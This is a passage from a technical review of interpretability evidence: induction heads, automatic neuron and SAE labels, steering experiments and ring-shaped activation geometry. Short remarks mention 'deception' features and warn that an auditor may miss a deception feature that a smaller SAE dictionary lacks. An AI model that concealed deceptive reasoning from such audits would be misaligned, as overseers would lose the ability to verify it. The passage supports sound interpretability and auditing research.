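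Voita and colleagues could remove a larger share of encoder heads than Michel and colleagues partly because the encoder in their experiment kept training during the removal. Some heads took over new functions. Positional heads, for example, began to follow grammar as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these functions matter for translation than that any particular head is irreplaceable. Voita and colleagues also looked for labels mainly among heads that another method had already ranked as important, so the result doesn't show that heads with tidy patterns are usually important.

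### The match-and-copy rule

The best-known claim drawn from an attention pattern is about induction heads, which continue repeated text, as in the earlier "Dursley" example. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (matching), and it must make the model more likely to output that token next (copying).

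Take the sequence "red cup sky red cup sky".

| Position | Current token | Head attends to | Head promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | red | Position 2, just after the earlier "red" | cup |
| 5 | cup | Position 3, just after the earlier "cup" | sky |
| 6 | sky | Position 4, just after the earlier "sky" | red |

The head always attends two positions back, so its large weights form a stripe parallel to the main diagonal in a grid with a row for each current token and a column for each token it can attend to. An earlier head has marked the "cup" at position 2 as following "red", and the query from the second "red" matches that mark.

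The stripe is evidence only of matching. To establish copying, a researcher has to examine how the head affects the output. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that scored 0.85 for matching but only 0.20 for copying. Given the same passage in English, French and German, the head attends to the words that come next in the earlier versions. Its stripe wobbles because word order differs between the languages.

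### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens instead of identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier text in its prompt. They measured it as

(prediction error at token 50) − (prediction error at token 500)

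They presented six lines of evidence from 34 models.

| Evidence | Finding | Intervention? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Induction heads appear in the same short period of training in which in-context learning jumps from under 0.15 to about 0.4 | No | Small and large, except those with one layer |
| Changed architecture | When heads can match the preceding token without help, in-context learning appears in one-layer models and appears earlier in two-layer models | Yes, on the design | One and two layers |
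| Ablation | Removing induction heads greatly reduces in-context learning | Yes, on the heads | Small only |
| Abstract behaviour | Some heads that copy random tokens also help to translate or to recognize sentence templates | No | Large |
| Reading the weights | The weights of a small model implement matching and copying | No | Small, without feed-forward blocks |
| Continuity | Large models go through the same changes in training as small ones | No | Extrapolation from small to large |

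The architecture experiment is a good test because it follows from the proposed mechanism. A one-layer model has no earlier head to mark each token with its predecessor. Olsson and colleagues therefore blended each key with the one before it,

new key_j = s × key_j + (1 − s) × key_(j−1)

and let training choose *s* for each head. If in-context learning depended on something else that one-layer models lack, this change should not have helped.

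The strongest evidence came from ablation, which showed that induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning in small models without feed-forward blocks. Results were less decisive for small models with feed-forward blocks. The researchers did not have ablations for their full-scale models, so they rated that evidence as correlational. They called the whole case "preliminary and indirect", and warned that other kinds of head might form at the same time in larger models and that induction heads might matter less by the end of training than during the sudden jump.

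### What later ablations changed

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing a small number of these heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32 percent, bringing it close to chance. On ordinary language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of seeing examples in the prompt.

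Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that such experiments may give induction heads credit for the work of function-vector heads. These heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the opposite". To find them, the researchers averaged a head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then inserted the average into a run where the example answers were shuffled:

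score = P(correct answer, with the average inserted) − P(correct answer, without it)

In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2 percent of heads by function-vector score hardly overlapped with the top 2 percent of induction heads. But the two properties were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating many induction heads also removes function-vector heads.

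Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and sparing the top induction heads when they ablated function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy (accuracy on a task after ten examples in the prompt) about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had about the same effect.

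The result also depended on the measure. By the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in prediction error, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to, because they use "in-context learning" to mean different things.

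The comparison is somewhat uneven because Yin and Steinhardt chose induction heads by their attention stripe but function-vector heads by their causal effect on few-shot tasks. Heads that have passed one causal test should do better on a similar one. The researchers used different tasks for selection and evaluation, which rules out simple overfitting but does not remove this advantage. The control also does not show how heads that score highly on both measures work.

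Training records suggest a link between induction heads and function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and the researchers found none that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. This fits Olsson and colleagues' warning that the mechanism might change after the initial jump.

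In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads by inserting short repeated sequences of random tokens into the text early in training, while keeping the amount of computation fixed. In their two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. Among the billion-parameter models, the one trained on natural text alone did best on tasks like those Yin and Steinhardt used.

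Removing the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer still lowered that model's score on these tasks by 19.5 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for removing random heads. In the matching model trained with repeated sequences, the drops were 14.5 and 2.6 percent. More visible induction activity therefore did not mean that the model depended on it more. Sabry and Belz did not report excluding function-vector heads from the ablation, so their results do not settle the disagreement with Yin and Steinhardt.

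Induction heads may depend on more than the head that marks preceding tokens. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching" heads that help a model infer which token-to-token rules currently apply. Zeroing these heads weakened the induction heads' ability to learn from the prompt.

The evidence still supports the claims that some attention heads, called induction heads, match and copy tokens, and that these heads drive in-context learning in small models without feed-forward blocks. In larger models, they help with repeated patterns and with predicting later tokens, but the evidence no longer supports treating them as the main mechanism of few-shot learning.

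### From reading patterns to changing heads

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how practice has changed since the 2019 dispute. Researchers still use attention patterns to suggest hypotheses, but they increasingly test those hypotheses by removing or rescaling heads. The review describes work by Basile and colleagues, who label a head by the words that best describe its output instead of by where it attends. Multiplying the output of colour-related heads by −1 made a vision-language model leave colours out of its descriptions, and multiplying it by 5 filled the descriptions with colour words. Suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic output by 34 to 51 percent, much more than suppressing random heads did.

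These experiments test a more specific prediction than early pruning did, because the output has to change in the way the label implies. But Kadem and Zheng note that a head can have several unrelated functions, and that large edits can put a model into states that never occur in normal use. Their account of older work also differs from the original papers. They say Michel and colleagues showed that 70 to 90 percent of BERT's heads can be removed, but the original figure is 40 percent. They list positional heads among the least important in Voita and colleagues' study, which found the opposite.

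Some recent work treats an attention pattern as one measurement among several. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. It considers one possible explanation, that they attend too much to the forbidden word and too little to "do not". In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and "do not" received 0.006 either way. The researchers concluded that attention at that step did not separate failures from successes, and that the weights show where information can flow, not whether the model uses it.

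## Claims about what a neuron or SAE feature in a language model means

Researchers can display an attention head's pattern as a grid, but a neuron or SAE feature has only one activation per token, so they usually label it from the texts that activate it most. A label such as "bridges" describes what the neuron or feature responds to, but readers can easily take it to describe how the model uses it as well.

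### Writing and scoring a label

A person can read the top-activating texts for a few hundred neurons. Language models have far more neurons than that, and SAEs can have millions of features, so most labels now come from another language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard procedure. GPT-4 reads passages in which a neuron was active and writes a short label. In a separate step, it receives only the label and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The label's score is

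score = correlation between predicted and actual activations

According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Anthropic used a similar approach for SAE features. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

The formula does not include the model's output, so in the toy network with two wheel units, the label "wheel" would score 1 for both units, even though unit A has no effect on the network's output.

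A high score can also mislead readers about what activates a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In the table, precision is the share of the pictures fitting the label which activate the neuron, and recall is the share of the activating pictures which fit the label. IoU is the overlap measure that network dissection uses.

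| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A common check is to show people the top-activating examples and ask whether the label fits. This measures only recall, so the label "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including correlation, but correlation fails when researchers calculate it on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, as Bills and colleagues did.

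### One neuron with three meanings

A label may fit every top-activating text and still depend on which dataset the texts came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer and found a different pattern in each dataset.

| Source of the sentences | What the top examples had in common |
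|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Someone takes out an object |

To find out how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four collections. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, others the sentences that most activated a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 neurons), and others random sentences. The annotators did not know whether the sentences in a set were chosen for high activation or at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 for random directions and only 4 of 29 for random sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections.

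The result for random directions is more damaging. If random directions, which there is no reason to think BERT uses, produce patterns as often as neurons do, then finding a pattern for a neuron is not evidence that the neuron represents a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vector space. BERT gives similar vectors to sentences on similar topics, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences farthest in any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic. The annotators' imagination probably contributed too, since one found 23 patterns in 40 sets and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

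Some directions in BERT have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted the sentences in each of four collections into five groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did so in all four collections for 1.9 percent of the neuron–word pairs. Chance would produce a steady trend in a single collection 1.7 percent of the time, and in all four far less often. But looking at the ten sentences that activate a neuron most is a poor way to find such directions, because a sentence involves several concepts.

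The claim that neuron 221 detects questions about songs is refuted as a general account of what the neuron responds to, though it may still describe the neuron's behavior on Quora questions. Refuting it did not require editing the network.

### The sentiment neuron

The evidence for the sentiment neuron is much better and includes an intervention. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found the sentiment neuron by training a simple classifier to tell from these units whether a review was positive. A threshold on this neuron alone classified 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for all the units together. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that the neuron contained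 almost all the model's information about sentiment.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) deleted the unit from the classifier's input and retrained it. If the unit did what the interpretation claimed, the retrained classifier should do badly.

| Units available to the classifier | Accuracy on short film reviews | Accuracy on IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
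| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron made almost no difference. On the short reviews, 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the neuron alone. These results refute the claim that one unit holds nearly all the information about sentiment. The neuron is a good summary of information that many other units also carry.

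Donnelly and Roegiest also added "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, and the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell to 52.17 percent. The classifier therefore relies largely on the sentiment of the most recent words. This fits a plot by Radford and colleagues in which the sentiment neuron's value changes over the course of a review.

These tests removed the unit from a classifier, not from the language model, so they do not show whether the model uses it to generate text. Radford and colleagues tested that in the steering experiment described earlier, where fixing the unit at 1 produced positive reviews. When they fixed it at −1, every review contained negative sentences, though some also contained positive ones. This supports the claim that the unit influences the sentiment of generated text, but they present only sample reviews and do not compare the edit's success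 rate with that of the same edit to other units.

Later work moved from single neurons to directions across many neurons. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, in a range of newer models, one such direction captures most of the variation in sentiment, and that intervening on it affects the models' behaviour on artificial tasks and real film reviews.

### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2

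Bills and colleagues applied their automatic procedure to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In its summary of the project, OpenAI reports that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI also warns that the labels do not cover a neuron's effects on the rest of the network. For instance, a neuron that activates on full stops might make the model capitalize the next word or help it count sentences.

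In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they generated sentences containing words that fit it and checked whether the neuron activated. They also collected words that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

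The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 wrote the labels from strong activations. The real pairings of labels and neurons scored 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the labels do contain information. But among these high-scoring labels, the original score correlated at −0.1 with the new measure, so it did not help identify the more accurate ones.

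Huang and colleagues show how a wrong label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used five top-activating passages and five random ones. The top passages all contain "2000", so only a random passage could expose the error. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

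1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

The error would therefore go unnoticed about 99.5 percent of the time, even though the label is wrong for about half the years it names.

Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the model uses the information a neuron is said to carry. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value on "The year after 2023 is" with its value on "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer to 2001. Because patching one neuron might not be enough to change an answer, they patched groups of neurons from the same layer, on tasks such as converting units, choosing a verb's tense and naming capitals. They chose the neurons by GPT-4's labels, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test sentences.

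Huang and colleagues found that, on most tasks, patching the neurons with the right labels changed the model's answers about as often as patching random ones. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by a simple measure of how well their activations tracked the concept. In the first layer, patching the top 20 percent of neurons by that measure produced 80 percent of the effect of patching the whole layer, which shows that the test could detect neurons that matter. Patching a single neuron did not change the model's answer on any task.

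The results thus refute the use claim for most of the concepts tested, and the response claim needs revising even for the best labels. Part of the problem is that many labels are vague. More than 30 percent contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether a neuron labeled "pizza and related food items" should activate on cheese.

### The SAE objective

Researchers hoped that SAE features would be easier to label correctly than neurons. Whether they are depends partly on the training objective, which adds a penalty on the coefficients to the error of the rebuilt vector. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this penalty for an activation vector *x*:

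λ × (f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + …)

Here *fᵢ(x)* is the coefficient of feature *i*, which is never negative, and ‖*dᵢ*‖ is the length of its direction.

The penalty multiplies each coefficient by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector, by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction.

The best dictionary under this objective may not consist of the network's own concepts. For example, suppose a network represents "French" as (1, 0) and "legal text" as (0, 1), so a French contract has the activation vector (1, 1). The table compares two ways to rebuild this vector exactly from directions of length one.

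| Features used | Coefficients | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French" and "legal text" | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2λ |
| "French legal text", with direction (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41λ |

If French contracts are common in the training text, a separate feature for them lowers the SAE's sparsity penalty. A researcher who reads the texts that activate it most will correctly label it "French legal text", even though the language model has no such concept.

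### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest had about 34 million features, but 65 percent of them never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. They tested claims about what the labelled features respond to and claims about how the model uses them.

To test whether features respond to what their labels describe, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fit the label of each of four features. Passages that activated the features strongly fit the labels very well. The strongest activations of a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and monuments. The four features also activated on relevant images, though the SAE was trained only on text. Templeton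 and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to interpret, and say they are not representative.

To test whether the model uses its features, Templeton and colleagues steered it with individual ones. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They conclude that features can both respond to abstract concepts and cause related behaviour.

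The bridge result confirms that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge, but such a large edit is weak evidence of how much the feature contributes at its normal values. For features with labels such as "deception", Templeton and colleagues also caution that a model can know about lies, or be able to lie, without actually lying.

### Random directions and other dictionaries

Successfully steering a model with one feature does not show that the SAE has found the units in which the network computes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

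They compared two quantities. Explained variance measures how well an SAE rebuilds the data:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the data from its mean)

Recovery measures whether the SAE found the true directions, by comparing each one with the most similar direction in the learned dictionary. In real text some concepts are much rarer than others, so one version of the data had both common and rare features. All four types of SAE explained 71 percent of the variance in this version, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 43 percent. The SAEs found mostly the common features.

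When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 percent of them, while another type of SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about two thirds of the variance. So SAEs can find the true features under favourable conditions, but they can also explain much of the variance without finding them. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance, but that does not show that they found the model's true features.

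No one knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines whose training they deliberately restricted. The first kept the dictionary directions at their random starting values. The second did the same with the encoder weights, which determine when each feature activates. The third let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the starting values at 0.8 or higher. The table shows the main results from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models.

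| Measure | Trained SAEs | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting known properties from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline, which came closest to the trained SAEs on explained variance and labels, is not entirely random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a learned component 0.6 times its own length, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Each baseline also trains some of its parts. Still, the comparison shows that good scores on these measures are not evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. As with the random directions in BERT, a label can accurately describe what activates an arbitrary direction.

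Randomizing the language model instead of the SAE causes a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In several settings, the feature labels scored about as well as those for trained transformers.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same model. Some could replace a similar existing feature. Others made the rebuilt activations more accurate when added, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The researchers then trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary and found that many were combinations of simpler ones, like "French legal text" in the example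 above, so large dictionaries contain features that are not basic units.

If an auditor finds no deception feature in an SAE dictionary, a larger dictionary may still contain one.

### Features that describe inputs and features that change outputs

A label drawn from top-activating texts describes the text that activates a feature, but steering depends on how the feature changes the text that follows. For example, a feature that activates on the word "Paris" may help the model predict "France" or "Seine". A different feature might activate after "The capital of France is" and make "Paris" more likely. Someone who wants the model to write about Paris would probably choose the feature labelled "Paris", which may not have that effect.

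*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad et al., 2025) measured the difference between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the model's output. The researchers used the logit lens to list the tokens that each feature's direction would promote if it acted directly on the output. A feature's input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates it. Its output score measures how well they match the changes in the model's writing when the feature is used for steering.

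Arad and colleagues found that features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores steered poorly, even when they seemed relevant to the target concept. A steering attempt may therefore fail because the researcher picked the wrong kind of feature, even when the SAE contains a useful one. The experiments used only Gemma 2 models and changed one feature at a time. Part of the advantage comes from how the output score is defined, because it already measures a feature's effect on what the model writes.

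*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour, which researchers often use for steering, were not the best choice across several tasks and steering methods. Other features, with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour, often steered about as well. The paper attributes this to a concept being split over several features.

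One response is to include a feature's effects in its label. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate the computation of a feed-forward block. They used the weights to list the tokens that should activate a feature and the tokens that the feature should promote. They could check the first list by running the model on each token and keeping those that activated the feature. They had no such check for the promoted tokens and treated that part of the label as optional.

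### Audits by ablation and steering

In 2026, researchers began to check systematically whether the features selected using activation data are the ones whose removal affects the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2, which assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first in a statistical analysis of activations barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards, as an illustration.

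They also proved that activation data cannot, in general, determine how steering will change a model's output. Suppose one model computes its output as *h₁* and another as *h₁ + 5h₂*, and *h₂* is 0 on every prompt in the dataset. The two models have identical activations and outputs on those prompts, so every statistic calculated from them is the same. But steering that adds 1 to *h₂* changes the second model's output by 5 and leaves the first model's output unchanged.

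A researcher with access to the weights can get the missing information from the gradient. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an edit as

average over prompts of (edit · gradient of the output)

In tests on four combinations of model and SAE, the gradient estimate correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 percent of the cases where ablation had any effect. A probe fitted to the activations was right in only 17 to 35 percent. One weakness of such a probe is that it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when the feature was active only on earlier tokens. The gradient estimate is exact only for very small edits and becomes less reliable for strong steering.

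An SAE direction can also match a feature but fail to activate when that feature is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions, and counted a feature as found if some dictionary direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched directions never activated when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In a well-trained SAE, this happened for 2 of the 22.

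The problem remains even in good SAEs because a network can save space by giving two features opposite directions. If "hot" is +1 on some line and "cold" is −1, a dictionary with only the +1 direction matches both features perfectly when the sign is ignored. But when "cold" is present, the coefficient is ReLU(−1) = 0, so monitoring it will never reveal "cold", and ablating it has no effect. Subtracting the same direction still steers the network towards "cold", so a feature can fail an ablation test and pass a steering test.

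Bal repeated the audit on a published GPT-2 SAE, using 83 concepts. Only 7 had a close match in the dictionary, and 1 of the 7 was inert. Seven matches are too few for a reliable rate, and the toy results cannot be carried over to large models.

### What a label has to pass

SAEs can be useful even if their features are not the model's own units. Researchers can train a probe on labelled examples if they already know what they are looking for, such as sentiment. Otherwise they need a list of candidates, which a dictionary of labelled features provides. In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) endorse using SAEs for this kind of exploration. Leask and colleagues likewise suggest choosing whichever dictionary size suits the task. This is a good defence of SAEs, but it leaves every label as an untested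 hypothesis.

When the target is known in advance, simpler methods can outperform SAE features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test in which a Llama model was steered to answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations in two languages scored 84.5, while the same approach with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

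Suppose a researcher labels a feature "French" and claims that the model uses it to write in French. The claim that the feature responds to French text should be tested on new texts from several sources. These should include Spanish text and English text about France, which might activate the feature if the label is wrong. The label should also predict this feature's activations better than those of similar features.

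For the use claim, the researcher has to predict a change in the output, for example that ablating the feature while the model is writing French will make French words less likely. The edit must change only the feature. Replacing the model's activation with the version that the SAE rebuilt also deletes everything the SAE failed to capture, which can harm the output by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference:

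new activation = old activation + (new coefficient − old coefficient) × feature direction

A researcher who tests a feature by changing its coefficient should use a value that occurs naturally and check that the effect exceeds that of equally large edits in other directions. The researcher should also measure what else changes, since an edit that makes all text less fluent will make French less likely too. If ablating the feature has no effect, the feature may still matter, because other features may carry the same information.

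A label that meets these conditions has passed a causal test as a claim about one direction in one model. That direction still may not be one of the units the model computes with, because the crippled SAEs did as well as the trained ones at targeted edits.

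## Rings, maps and grids found in activations

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single direction, but some concepts don't fit on a line. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, and in several language models their activations form a ring in calendar order. Researchers have also found a world map in the activations for place names, and a grid in the activations for words whose grid arrangement appeared only in the prompt.

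These plots can suggest that the shape exists in the activations, that the network uses it, and that points between the data also represent something. Under the third claim, the continuity assumption, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday on the ring would represent something like Monday night.

### How a shape appears in a plot

An activation vector in a mid-sized language model has about 4,000 numbers, so a researcher has to reduce it to two or three before plotting it. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this without labels. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If *u₁* and *u₂* are the first two directions and *m* is the average vector, PCA plots activation *x* at

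(u₁ · (x − m), u₂ · (x − m))

If the days appear in calendar order, that order comes from the activations, but the researcher chooses which activations to average and which components to plot.

A linear probe, by contrast, uses labels. To draw a world map, a researcher fits a matrix *W* that maps each place's activation *x* as closely as possible to its latitude and longitude, then applies *W* to places left out of the fitting. A probe can find a pattern too faint for a PCA plot, but it can also create a pattern that the activations don't have. The points for the seven days of the week normally span six dimensions, and a linear probe that uses all six can place them anywhere, including on a ring in alphabetical order. Testing the probe on new sentences about the same seven days would not reveal the problem.

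### The weekday ring

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results with PCA. In GPT-2, three groups produced rings, one each for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years. Mistral had the weekday and month rings. The rings usually showed best in the second and third principal components, because the first mostly reflected how strongly the features were active.

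GPT-2's activations contain the weekday ring, but the model cannot calculate with weekdays. It got 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" right, where guessing would get 7. Mistral got 31 and Llama 3 8B got 29, so Engels and colleagues used those two models to test whether the ring affects the answers.

They edited the activation at the word "Monday". First they kept only its five largest principal components, to limit overfitting, and fitted a probe that placed day *d* at

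(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

They then moved Monday's point to another day's position on the ring and set everything outside the ring's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the ring, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

The experiment shows that two dimensions carry enough information to specify the day in the question. It provides less evidence that the circular order matters, because the same edit could work if the days were seven distinct points in a scrambled order.

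### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not turn halfway around the ring of months, as one might naturally guess from small networks trained on modular addition, which compute with circles.

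Rotation and addition give the same answers but pass through different intermediate values.

| Question | Intermediate value under rotation | Intermediate value under addition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month after February | 3 | 3 | March |
| Seven months after August | 3 | 15 | March |

Feucht and colleagues first located the calculation so that they could find the intermediate value. They searched for small sets of directions whose values they could swap between prompts with predictable effects. The feed-forward block of layer 18 combines the starting month and the number of months to add at the last token.

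They then patched activations from month questions into ordinary sums such as "a+b=". An activation from "six months after August" made the model output 14. Month questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers, as the addition account predicts. The patch never made the model name a month, and it produced the predicted sum in more than 60 percent of cases, counting those where the model added an extra 100 and wrote, for example, 114 instead of 14.

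The reverse patch also worked. Inserting an activation from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February", and across such patches the model gave the predicted month about as often as it answers unedited month questions correctly. The model's mistakes also fit the account. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching shows that it had computed the correct sum, 30. Among month questions that it answered incorrectly, 63 percent of patches revealed the correct sum.

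Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of that feed-forward block, do most of the adding. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the block lowered it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each period corresponds to a ring of its own, on which the sum *n* has the angle

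2πn / period

The numbers 4 and 14 share a position on the ring with period 10, and all even numbers share a position on the ring with period 2. When the researchers zeroed the two neurons with period 2, probability shifted to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. So the network calculates with rings, but their periods suit decimal numbers rather than the 12 months.

The ring of months is also missing where the calculation happens. Feucht and colleagues found it at the word for the starting month in every layer. At the last token, a ring for the answer did not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, although information about the answer was present there after layer 18. Their account covers one model and one kind of question, and they did not determine how the model turns 14 into February.

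In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) separated a day's identity from its place in the week by telling models that a scrambled order of the days was the only valid one. They then replaced the activation for the day in the question with that of another day. Gemma-31B always answered with the day that followed the substituted one in the scrambled order. With the normal calendar, the same edit always produced the normal next day. The activation therefore supplies the day's identity, and the prompt determines which day comes next. Because the test replaced the whole activation, it does not show which directions carry the identity. The effect was clean only in the larger models.

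### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the representation is continuous. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation for "Monday" slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday.

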